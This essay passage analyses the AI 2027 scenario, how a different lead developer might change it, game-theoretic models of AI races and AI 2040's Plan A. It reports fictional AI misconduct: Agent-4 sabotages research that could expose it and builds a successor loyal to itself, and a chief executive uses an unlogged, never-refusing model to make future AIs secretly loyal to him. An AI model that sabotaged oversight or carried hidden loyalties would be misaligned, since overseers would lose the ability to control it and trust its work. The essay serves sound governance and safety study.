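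A company founded on safety commitments would make several of the same decisions for different reasons. It would want to automate AI research, because only a company with a lead can give up some of it to work on safety. It would also keep Agent-2 in-house, and outsiders couldn't tell its motive from OpenBrain's, since OpenBrain also claims to be acting responsibly. It would differ in what it told the public. If it published its finding that Agent-2 might survive on its own outside the company, people would learn of it in January 2027, nine months before the leak in *AI 2027*. Congress, which starts issuing subpoenas in October in the story, would have most of a year longer to respond. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that in such a fast takeoff safety depends on a company's leaders, its alignment team and its ordinary employees. He thinks that making companies publish safety cases, their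 detailed arguments that a system is safe, could raise the number of people checking their plans from tens to hundreds.

It is harder to judge whether such a company would stop using Agent-4. Its leaders would probably need less proof, so they might shelve the model in September, before there was a committee to overrule them. But if they sincerely believed they were the most responsible developer, they could also reason that a pause of a few months would hand the lead to a less careful American competitor, three months behind, as well as to DeepCent. The government might not allow the pause anyway. In the story, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and gives up the idea only after intense protests from employees. The security clearances it demands in May also push out people sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain can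 manage without them, but a company founded by such people would lose much of its staff, perhaps including the ones who would have insisted on a pause.

*AI 2027* already includes a state project for comparison, which China builds around DeepCent. The government sends over 80% of new chips to a single site next to a nuclear power plant and cuts it off from outside networks. When the United States retaliates for China's theft from OpenBrain, its cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage. So the AI Futures Project assumes that a state will accept the inconvenience of strong security, but that a private company won't, at least until the government forces it to. An American state project would probably be harder to steal from than OpenBrain, and it would have no products to sell and no need to court the White House.

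State control doesn't make the AI safer in the story, because DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings. This is weak evidence about what a leading state project would do, since DeepCent differs from OpenBrain in country, chips and position in the race as well as ownership. China is interested in an arms control treaty because it is losing, and American diplomats rebuff it because their side is winning. A leading American state project would answer to the same White House, which believes it must keep building more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China, so the project would probably keep using Agent-4.

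Replacing OpenBrain with an open-weight developer, which publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, breaks the most links. China wouldn't have to steal the weights. With Agent-1's weights it could speed up its research by nearly 50%, and so could every American competitor with enough chips. The developer would keep some of its lead, because publishing weights doesn't give anybody more chips. In the original scenario, DeepCent has Agent-2 from February 2027 and is still only half as fast as OpenBrain in August. But an open-weight developer couldn't meaningfully pause, because if Agent-4's weights were already public, shelving the model would leave everyone else's copies running.

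The government would probably step in before then. In the scenario, external evaluators retrain Agent-3-mini on biological weapons data and find that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. Officials think terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization, and their only reassurance is that the model stays on OpenBrain's servers, where it resists misuse. Alexander expects the pressure to come sooner, once AIs are good at hacking, with governments pushing companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to stop releasing models until they can show that nobody can use them for hacking. He also expects the best open models to stay a year or two behind, which is about as long as the whole intelligence explosion takes in the scenario. On his assumptions, an open-weight developer that reached the front would soon have to stop releasing its weights.

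### Is the story about OpenAI?

SE Gyges, the critic who thought readers had taken *AI 2027* as a warning about China, also considers it favorable to OpenAI. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion, so Gyges thinks it can survive only if some future AI turns out to be enormously profitable, which is what happens to OpenBrain. Gyges thinks working at OpenAI shaped what Kokotajlo finds plausible, but doesn't accuse him of promoting the company on purpose, since he quit and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Another commenter, who knew Kokotajlo earlier, answered that he held broadly similar views before he joined and that most of his co-authors have never worked for an AI company.

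Gyges makes a claim about bias that is difficult to settle, but also one that can be tested by replacing OpenBrain with another company. Gyges argues that the story would look very different in places if the leader were Google, which would be much more likely to use a vastly improved model internally and much less likely to sell it to the public. A commenter, S.K., replies that the story would make sense as written with any company in OpenBrain's role. S.K. thinks the same is true of China, because Beijing would still have merged Moonshot with DeepSeek, Alibaba and the rest if Moonshot had been the leading Chinese company. S.K. adds that if a civil war destroyed every American AI company, DeepCent would probably still automate its research and might still build something like Agent-4.

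S.K. is right about most of the large events. Putting research first, keeping the best model in-house, merging the Chinese companies and feeling pressure not to slow down all follow from a close race. Any closed American company in the lead would have similar reasons.

Gyges is right about July 2027. Evaluators tell OpenBrain that Agent-3-mini looks extremely dangerous, but it sells the model anyway. A firm with plenty of cash has much less reason to take that risk, as Gyges pointed out in a later comment about DeepMind. Without the release, programmers would not have become almost unemployable that summer, investors would not have put billions into startups built on the model, and the public would have known much less when the leak came in October. But OpenBrain differs less from Google than Gyges first suggested, because, as S.K. pointed out, OpenBrain also keeps its strongest models for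 itself and sells reduced versions. Gyges accepted that the argument might not require selling the strongest models, but then argued that a small model trained from a larger one gives away some of what the larger one can do, so a company really worried about the larger model would sell neither.

S.K. and Gyges both skip the decisions where companies might differ most. The theft of Agent-2, the secrecy about its abilities and the vote on Agent-4 all depend on how much an organisation will give up for safety, so S.K.'s "any company" is too strong for these. Gyges's objection is about revenue, which explains what a company sells better than how well it guards its models or how readily it stops development.

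They also disagree about the sale of rivals' computing power to OpenBrain in the slowdown ending. Gyges considers this extremely good for OpenAI. S.K. replies that the projects might be merged instead of being subdued by OpenBrain. The text partly supports this, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the rivals' leaders cooperate, accept token payments and, with much of their staff, join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The deal would be just as good for any other leading company, so it doesn't show that OpenBrain is OpenAI.

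Another disagreement is whether OpenBrain should be dominant at all. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* objects that smaller competitors often grow to rival a market leader, and that by February 2027 the story hasn't established why OpenBrain is safe from them. A commenter replied that OpenBrain is dominant by definition, because the name stands for whichever company is dominant. That definition guarantees that the story follows the leading company, but not that this company is months ahead or thinks as OpenBrain does.

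Whichever company leads has probably made AI research a priority, because one that neglected it would be unlikely to end up in front. Companies that spent heavily on security or paused for safety tests might also have fallen behind by 2027, so the leader may be somewhat less cautious than the average competitor. But that second effect depends on how far precautions set a company back, and the measure that would have slowed the theft of Agent-2 would have set OpenBrain back only slightly.

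### A chief executive who wants power

An author can also keep the company and change the person in charge, as the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* does with OpenBrain. The company's chief executive expects the government to sideline him, and in August 2027 he orders a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses and keeps no logs to make the company's future AIs secretly loyal to him. The White House still sets up its Oversight Committee, but too late, because Agent-4 is already working for him. He ends up as the real ruler behind a powerless president.

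The story assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in some tension, since it's hard to instill a goal that you can't check. Because of the third, a scenario with one clear leader carries more risk of this kind of takeover than one with three near-equals. Members of the team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if humans avoid an AI takeover. For illustration, if the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were 50%, the overall chance would be 1% to 10%.

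The assumption about the chief executive may be stronger than it needs to be. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, several people could seize control of the AIs, and Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine how they would justify it to themselves. Someone at the company thinks he must act before the President makes the AIs loyal to himself. The President thinks that nobody elected the company's chief executive. Either could seize power while sincerely believing that he was preventing someone else from doing so.

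One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, doubted that an AI's secret loyalty would be enough for a chief executive to take power. The reader guessed that having the AI subtly manipulate politics in his favor would raise his odds of becoming dictator by no more than a factor of ten, and that he would probably still fail because the odds were so low to begin with. The reader had little confidence in this guess, since it depends on how easily manipulation of social media algorithms can shift political power.

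### Averaging over several possible leaders

An author who doesn't know which company will lead can give each one a weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three possible leaders and that each has some chance of pausing for safety work when a rival is two months behind.

| | Chance of leading | Chance of pausing if it leads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
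| Company B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Company C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | | **0.27** |

The chance that the leader pauses, whoever it is, is 0.27, compared with 0.2 in a forecast that models only Company A, the favorite. Company B probably won't lead, but it accounts for more than half of the chance of a pause (0.15 out of 0.27). Someone writing a story in which the leader pauses should therefore consider putting B in the lead, even though A is more likely to be there.

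If all three companies were equally likely to pause, it wouldn't matter which one led, and a composite would lose nothing. Keeping the best model in-house is roughly such a case, because every closed developer has the same reason to do it. Modelling the companies separately is useful for decisions where they differ, such as how much to spend on security and whether to pause.

One could also give a composite company the average chance of pausing, 0.27. This works for a single event but not for two events that the same company is likely to cause. Suppose that the leader may also publish its evidence that the AI is misaligned, with a chance of 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C, and that for any given company this doesn't depend on whether it pauses. The average chance of publishing is 0.34, so the composite would both pause and publish with a chance of 0.27 × 0.34, or about 0.09. Calculating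 it company by company gives 0.01 + 0.135 + 0.002, or about 0.15. The composite's figure is too low because averaging ignores that B is the most likely to do both, and a long scenario contains many such combinations.

The weights need as much care as the chances of pausing. B's 0.3 must be its chance of leading at the time of the decision, and its caution may have slowed it by some months by then. If that lowered B's chance of leading to 0.1 and raised A's to 0.7, the chance of a pause would fall from 0.27 to 0.21, almost the same as for Company A alone.

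## Formal models of competition between AI developers

The three-company example above used invented probabilities of pausing, whereas game theorists try to derive such choices. They specify what each developer can do, what it knows and how much it values each outcome, then look for an equilibrium. Scenario authors can use the results to see which of their assumptions about actors affect the ending, and in which direction.

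### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposes a simple model that later researchers have extended. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

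A team that takes every precaution therefore gives up one point of capability, and µ determines how much that matters. If µ is 10, teams usually differ by several points, so the most capable one can be careful and still win. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

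When two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s to it and a win by the other team is worth (1 − e)s, so its expected gain is εes/µ. But in the half of races that it would have won anyway, its AI is slightly more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(2e). With n teams, each wins one race in n, so s = µ/(en). If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

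If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, strong teams are more careful than weak ones. Suppose both teams set their safety level by the rule s = kx. A rival's score then rises by 1 − k for each point of capability, so a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. The gain is ε × es/((1 − k)µ), and the loss is ε times the chance of winning, x/µ. Setting these equal gives k = 1/(1 + e). A weak team takes more risk because it rarely wins and so has little to lose.

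If the teams know each other's capabilities, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the next. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses Δ/e because it is the highest level of safety that gives the second team no reason to undercut it.

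Let µ = 2 and e = 1. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, choose s = 1, so there is no risk. Teams that know only their own capability choose s = x/2, and the average chance of disaster is 1/3. Teams that know every team's capability choose s = Δ, and the average chance is 5/12. The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and some variations, calculated from the paper's formulas.

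| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less hostile: e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| A third team: n = 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, µ = 10, e = 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Three teams, µ = 10, e = 1 | 0% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row shows why information can be dangerous. Ignorant teams already choose complete safety, so anything they learn can only make them less careful. A team cuts corners on safety if it learns that it is weak, or that it leads with a rival close behind. A leader that learns it is far ahead can't become any safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives. Before the race, each team's expected payoff is also higher if nobody will know anything (0.50) than if everybody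 will know everything (0.29).

In this model, lower enmity never increases the risk, but adding a third team or revealing every team's capability can raise or lower it. A third team usually raises the risk, but halves it when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and three teams are less likely than two to all be weak. The risk is also usually higher when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own, but in the last row it is lower.

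### Translating points into months

To apply the model to a story, its author needs to convert points of capability into months. Suppose, for illustration, that complete safety would delay a developer by twelve months, so that a three-month lead equals 0.25 points. If e is 1 and everyone knows the gap, the leader's safety is its lead in months divided by twelve. The chance of disaster is then 75% for a three-month lead and 25% for a nine-month lead, the two ends of the range in *AI 2027*, and 92% for the one-month lead in Veld's story. On these assumptions, cutting OpenBrain's lead from nine months to three triples the chance of disaster, though few readers would notice the change.

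A rival's enmity can matter as much as its distance behind the leader. Suppose an American rival is three months behind OpenBrain with an enmity of 0.25, and DeepCent is six months behind with an enmity of 1. Under the Δ/e rule, OpenBrain could be completely safe if it were racing only the American rival, but only 50% safe if it were racing only DeepCent. DeepCent therefore limits OpenBrain's safety more, despite being further behind. That would justify keeping the American companies in the background, as *AI 2027* does, but only if they don't much mind losing. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity, whatever its leaders think of their competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and adds a promise to share very large profits. Such a promise should have the same effect as lower enmity, since a company would lose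 less if a rival succeeded.

Adding a competitor to a scenario changes the leader's choice only if the newcomer is closer to the leader or more hostile than the existing rivals. If a scenario author doesn't know where the newcomer would stand, the best guess is that it makes the race closer. When µ = 2, the average gap between first and second is 0.67 points with two teams and 0.5 with three.

### Luck, and laggards who can still win

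In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a half-point lead wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and over 99% if m is 10. When m is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful, and risk generally rises with m.

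Luck also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. With µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, both states knowing each other's capabilities reduces the danger when m is below about 6 and increases it when m is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues link low values of m, where luck matters more, to early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high values to the final stretch. In a scenario, openness might therefore make actors safer in 2026 and more reckless in 2027, even if their motives stay the same.

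*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. The state that is behind can also deploy, and might win.

A larger lead isn't always safer. Its effect depends on the enmity between competitors multiplied by the chance that deploying a basic version settles the race, through either victory or disaster. If this product is small, nobody deploys anything risky. If it is moderate, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than a clear lead. If it is large, the laggard gambles with technology it doesn't fully understand, and the race becomes safer when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove this only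 under certain conditions, such as a low risk from deploying the weaker version, though it held in their calculations for many other values. When the model includes three states, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader, so the effect of another competitor depends on where it enters.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, if DeepCent fell further behind, OpenBrain could always be more careful. In the later model, falling further behind could instead push DeepCent to deploy Deep-2 before anyone there understood it. A scenario author who widens the gap has to decide whether the trailing developer still has a system worth taking risks to deploy.

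Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer, but it would also make a disaster more likely, because both states would stop holding back. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, in which companies use a safety breakthrough to build riskier and more capable systems. In that model, total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions, but competition can cancel the breakthrough's whole benefit. The breakthrough does reduce risk if a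 company is already developing about as fast as it can, because the company can't turn extra safety into extra speed. An alignment discovery would therefore help more in a scenario with reckless companies than in one with fairly careful ones.

### Developers who copy each other

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which 100 virtual developers race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

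If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize equally. Two unsafe developers also share it equally and reach it s times as quickly, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Both developers are better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/s. If s = 1.5, the risk p must be above about 33%.

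Whether safe development spreads depends on how it does against an equal mix of safe and unsafe opponents. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, s times as quickly but only with probability 1 − p. Safety therefore spreads only if 1/2 > (3/2)s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% when s = 1.5. When p is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off safe, but unsafe development takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful there. When p is below 33%, regulation could do harm by slowing down developers who are right to hurry.

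In a long race, the income developers earn during the race matters more than the prize for winning. With a setback risk of 60%, unsafe developers dominate short races, while safe and conditionally safe developers dominate long ones. A scenario's AGI date is therefore also an assumption about incentives. If AGI were twenty years away instead of two, safe behavior could spread among the same companies.

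People don't follow these thresholds closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a similar game in pairs, with the same speed advantage of 1.5 and a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The 78% threshold lies between the two higher values, but participants chose unsafe development about equally often at both. The games differ in other ways, including an uncertain finish, so this is not a clean test of the 2019 model. Participants tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and were more careful when ahead, which fits the idea that a frustrated laggard takes more risks. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned comparisons had found nothing, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

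*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and finds that language models followed more extreme policies than people did. A scenario author who asks a language model to play the companies may therefore get a more intense race than human executives would produce.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models let developers adjust their speed as they watch each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

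When both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard from racing is below this threshold, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a shared slower pace. A firm that slows down alone, against a rival that will race regardless, gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above this higher threshold, a firm gains by slowing down even against such a rival, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. With a constant hazard of 0.3, the firms can't sustain a shared slower pace at g = 0.5, but constant racing is no longer an equilibrium at g = 0.9.

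An author whose story falls in the middle region, where the payoffs alone don't determine the ending, has to explain what the companies expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by first slowing until the rival catches up, so a small error in the estimated payoffs could reverse the decision. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader can do better by giving up its lead. A scenario can therefore have OpenBrain let DeepCent catch up, and both then slow down, without assuming that either is generous.

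*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) takes some of its numbers from an AI Futures Project example with three companies. If the companies race, they take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

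Gan also works out how much of the hurry comes from rivalry. He assumes that money a month from now is worth 0.25% less than money today. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it would accept another month's delay only if that reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.75%. At racing speed, a month's delay reduces it by 8.3%. Impatience and indifference to others' losses therefore can't fully explain the race, and the rest has to come from the wish to beat rivals. But Gan assumed the racing speed and set the strength of rivalry to match it, so he shows how strong rivalry would have to be for companies to race this fast, not that it is that strong. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of rivalry makes his numbers fit.

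In Gan's model, if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than under a common rule. Replacing OpenBrain with a more conscientious company would therefore change the ending less than a story focused on OpenBrain's leaders might suggest. Adding companies gives each one a stronger incentive to race if the total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

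Much of the disagreement among recent models comes from their assumptions about what the runner-up gets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind keeps earning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that racing is the only rational strategy even when ruin is possible. Each player counts its own loss from ruin but ignores the other's, so both deploy too early. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A scenario author should decide what the runner-up gets before deciding whether anyone pauses.

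These models also complicate the earlier warning about information. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so hidden progress makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's models only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, and in the middle region a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. OpenBrain's secrecy about Agent-2 would have this effect. In Gan's model, companies that published all their findings immediately would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Publishing shares the capability itself, whereas Armstrong and colleagues consider only knowing how far ahead a rival is. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break away, less stable.

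### What the equations leave out

All these models treat a company or state as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. But OpenBrain's safety team and chief executive disagree about Agent-4, and the ending depends on two members of the joint committee. The enmity that matters is therefore that of the swing voters, which could be quite different from the organisation's average. Employees can also act against the decision by leaking a memo or resigning.

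Most of the models also assume that developers know how dangerous their choices are. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses a safety level of 0.5 and gets exactly that. People at OpenBrain disagree about whether Agent-4 is dangerous at all. If the leaders think a system is 90% safe when it is 30% safe, an equilibrium calculated from the true figure won't predict what they do. Developers can be just as wrong about their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Their model allows for uncertainty about a rival's capability, but the players still know which values are likely.

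The payoffs can partly capture the influence of boards and investors. For example, a company whose investors would withdraw if it fell behind has high enmity. Governments are harder to include because they can change the game during play. In the slowdown ending, the President closes OpenBrain's American rivals, which changes both the number of teams and the size of the lead. Most of the models hold the number of teams fixed. Han and colleagues model a simple regulator as a chance in each round that an unsafe developer is caught and loses that round's income. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator to *Racing to the Precipice*. According to another comment there, an AI needs some safety to be useful at all, which would weaken the assumption that every precaution slows development.

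These models also don't include the AIs as actors. They treat disaster as a chance event whose probability depends on the developers' choices. In the AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, Agent-4 sabotages research that might expose it and, in the race ending, designs a successor loyal to itself. An author who wants to model such an AI has to give it its own options and payoffs, and the equilibrium then depends on its choices as well as the companies'.

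## Checking that every actor in a scenario follows its interests

Game theorists can prove that no player would gain by changing course, but only after leaving out whatever doesn't fit the equations. A written scenario can include whistleblowers, swing voters and AIs with goals of their own, but nothing stops the writer from having one of them act foolishly because the plot needs it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is about catching such mistakes. It argues that many AI policy proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better.

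### Asking what happens next

Many people think, for example, that the United States should beat China to AGI. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do after winning. China would realize how far behind it was, declare an emergency and perhaps have its own AGI a year later. During that year the United States could try to cripple Chinese projects by hacking them, ask the United Nations to ban them, sell China a license, or enjoy the economic growth and do nothing. Someone writing the scenario has to choose among these options, which a politician who promises to win the race can avoid doing.

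Laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause have a similar problem. In *AI 2027*, a strict liability law would do little to change OpenBrain's decision about Agent-4, because a company fears damages only if there will still be courts to award them. Liability could still discourage other harms, such as criminal misuse, and the group accepts that a modest policy needn't solve everything. It suggests writing a scenario in which the modest policy does make a difference, then asking how implausible the events had to be.

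The group also tells authors to check whether the world is in equilibrium by going through the actors by hand and asking what each could gain by doing something else. *AI 2027*, for example, doesn't explain why the trailing American companies never pool their computing power. Antitrust law or mutual distrust might be the reason, and including that explanation would make the story stronger.

The essay's example is an international treaty on AI safety. A scenario writer can easily have the great powers sign one and forget that they would otherwise be racing, so each is probably looking for a way out of the treaty. Signing doesn't change what each side would gain by racing, so the treaty holds only if cheaters are likely to be caught and lose more than they gain.

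The group ran into this problem in a draft of its next scenario. It wanted the United States and China to pause development before either had an AI that could code better than the best humans. A robust agreement would be much more difficult without technology for checking that the other side had paused, and much of that technology didn't exist. So the group added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The group says this also changed what it wants governments to do now. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether anyone can verify them. An arms control specialist would probably have noticed the gap without writing a story, so the example is better evidence that the method helps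 people new to a subject than that it finds things experts miss.

### Vivid stories and erratic leaders

The group admits that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. Stories take longer to read than lists of principles. They also don't show which details the author is sure of or which ones the conclusion depends on, so critics may focus on trivia. Writing concretely can also make authors more confident while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over.

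The group thinks the biggest drawback may be getting too attached to one story. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more likely if they can easily imagine them, an effect called the simulation heuristic. Someone who has spent months picturing every step of a story may feel that the whole story is about as likely as any one step. The group therefore recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would work in many futures.

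It also claims only that a plausible story is necessary, not that it is enough. A construction firm bidding for a contract has to submit a blueprint. The blueprint alone doesn't win the contract, but a firm that can't produce one shouldn't get it.

A reader of the essay objects that the equilibrium question is useless for leaders like President Trump, whose tariffs and export control policies seem to come from ego or whim. The reader argues that if Xi Jinping mocked Trump's AI record on television, American policy would change massively even though both countries' interests stayed the same. The reader advises against treating a country as a rational actor unless it has consistently behaved like one.

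The group had already accepted in a footnote that actors don't always serve their own interests. They may be ignorant, fail to coordinate or overlook an option, and the author should then state the reason. Pride can be another reason. A president who hates to look weak gains personally from retaliating, and an author can write that down and follow its consequences, including those that are inconvenient for the plot. An unpredictable leader is harder to include, and the author may need several branches. But whims can explain anything, so if an author can invoke one whenever the plot needs a treaty signed, the check no longer rules anything out.

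### Who does what in *AI 2040*

The largest test of the method is the scenario the group was drafting, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published on July 9, 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Thomas Larsen was the lead author and the recommendation is addressed to US policymakers. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. On its blog, the project calls this plausible enough to aim for.

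In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat" and makes only good choices, while every other country behaves believably and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. So the authors ask whether each government is following its interests, except for the one they are advising. This is reasonable in a recommendation, because an adviser has to suppose that somebody might take the advice, but it means the story isn't evidence of whether the United States would do this. Five of the authors put the chance that it would at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide for executives. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", which may be higher because it covers more.

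In Hamamoto's account, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 a new president proposes a deal to China. Beijing has been worrying about job losses, unrest, rogue superintelligence, and what the United States might do to China after building superintelligence first. Under the deal, large owners of AI chips declare what they hold, each country's inspectors visit the other's datacenters, and all new training runs stop. Most of the world joins the arrangement, which becomes known as the Consortium. Training resumes in 2030 and stops again in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field. People spend the rest of the decade working out how to make smarter AIs trustworthy.

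The companies stay private. Alexander writes that existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling AI, but in monitored datacenters and below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They must also publish almost all their research, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the goal as multiple companies in multiple countries scaling up slowly. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, says that private companies would solve the alignment problem step by step while regulators set a low minimum standard.

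The leading company has the most to lose from these rules, since it would have to publish the methods that put it in front, so it has an obvious incentive to lobby against them. Companies do this successfully in Plan C, one of the alternatives to Plan A. They tell the president they can devote 20% of their computing power to safety research and still stay comfortably ahead of China, and the pause ends. In Plan A, a president with unusual foresight resists the lobbying. An official who wanted to know how to do the same would learn more from writing the scene in which the lobbying nearly works.

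The table shows what the authors assume about each actor in their alternatives, as Hamamoto summarizes them. One column of percentages gives the range of five authors' odds that the world takes each path. The other gives Eli Lifland's median estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI on that path.

| Plan | US government | US companies | China | Odds of this path | Chance of avoiding AI takeover |
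|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: verified slowdown | Proposes a deal and lets inspectors in | Stay private, publish research, obey a shared ceiling | Accepts, and would cheat if it paid | 3–15% | 72% |
| **B**: sabotage China | Refuses inspectors and attacks China's AI program | Merge into one project under the president | Retaliates | 8–15% | 50% |
| **C+**: domestic regulation | Slows companies by law, without sabotage | Obey for at least two months | Keeps developing AI | 8–25% | 45% |
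| **C**: burn the lead | Seeks a deal but refuses inspectors | The leader pauses reluctantly, then resumes | Wants to verify any deal, and closes in | 10–20% | 40% |
| **D**: race | Regulates lightly | Race at nearly full speed | A rival to beat | 25–50% | 25% |
| **S**: indefinite halt | Seeks a global moratorium | Stop frontier development but run existing models | Accepts | Not given separately | Not given |

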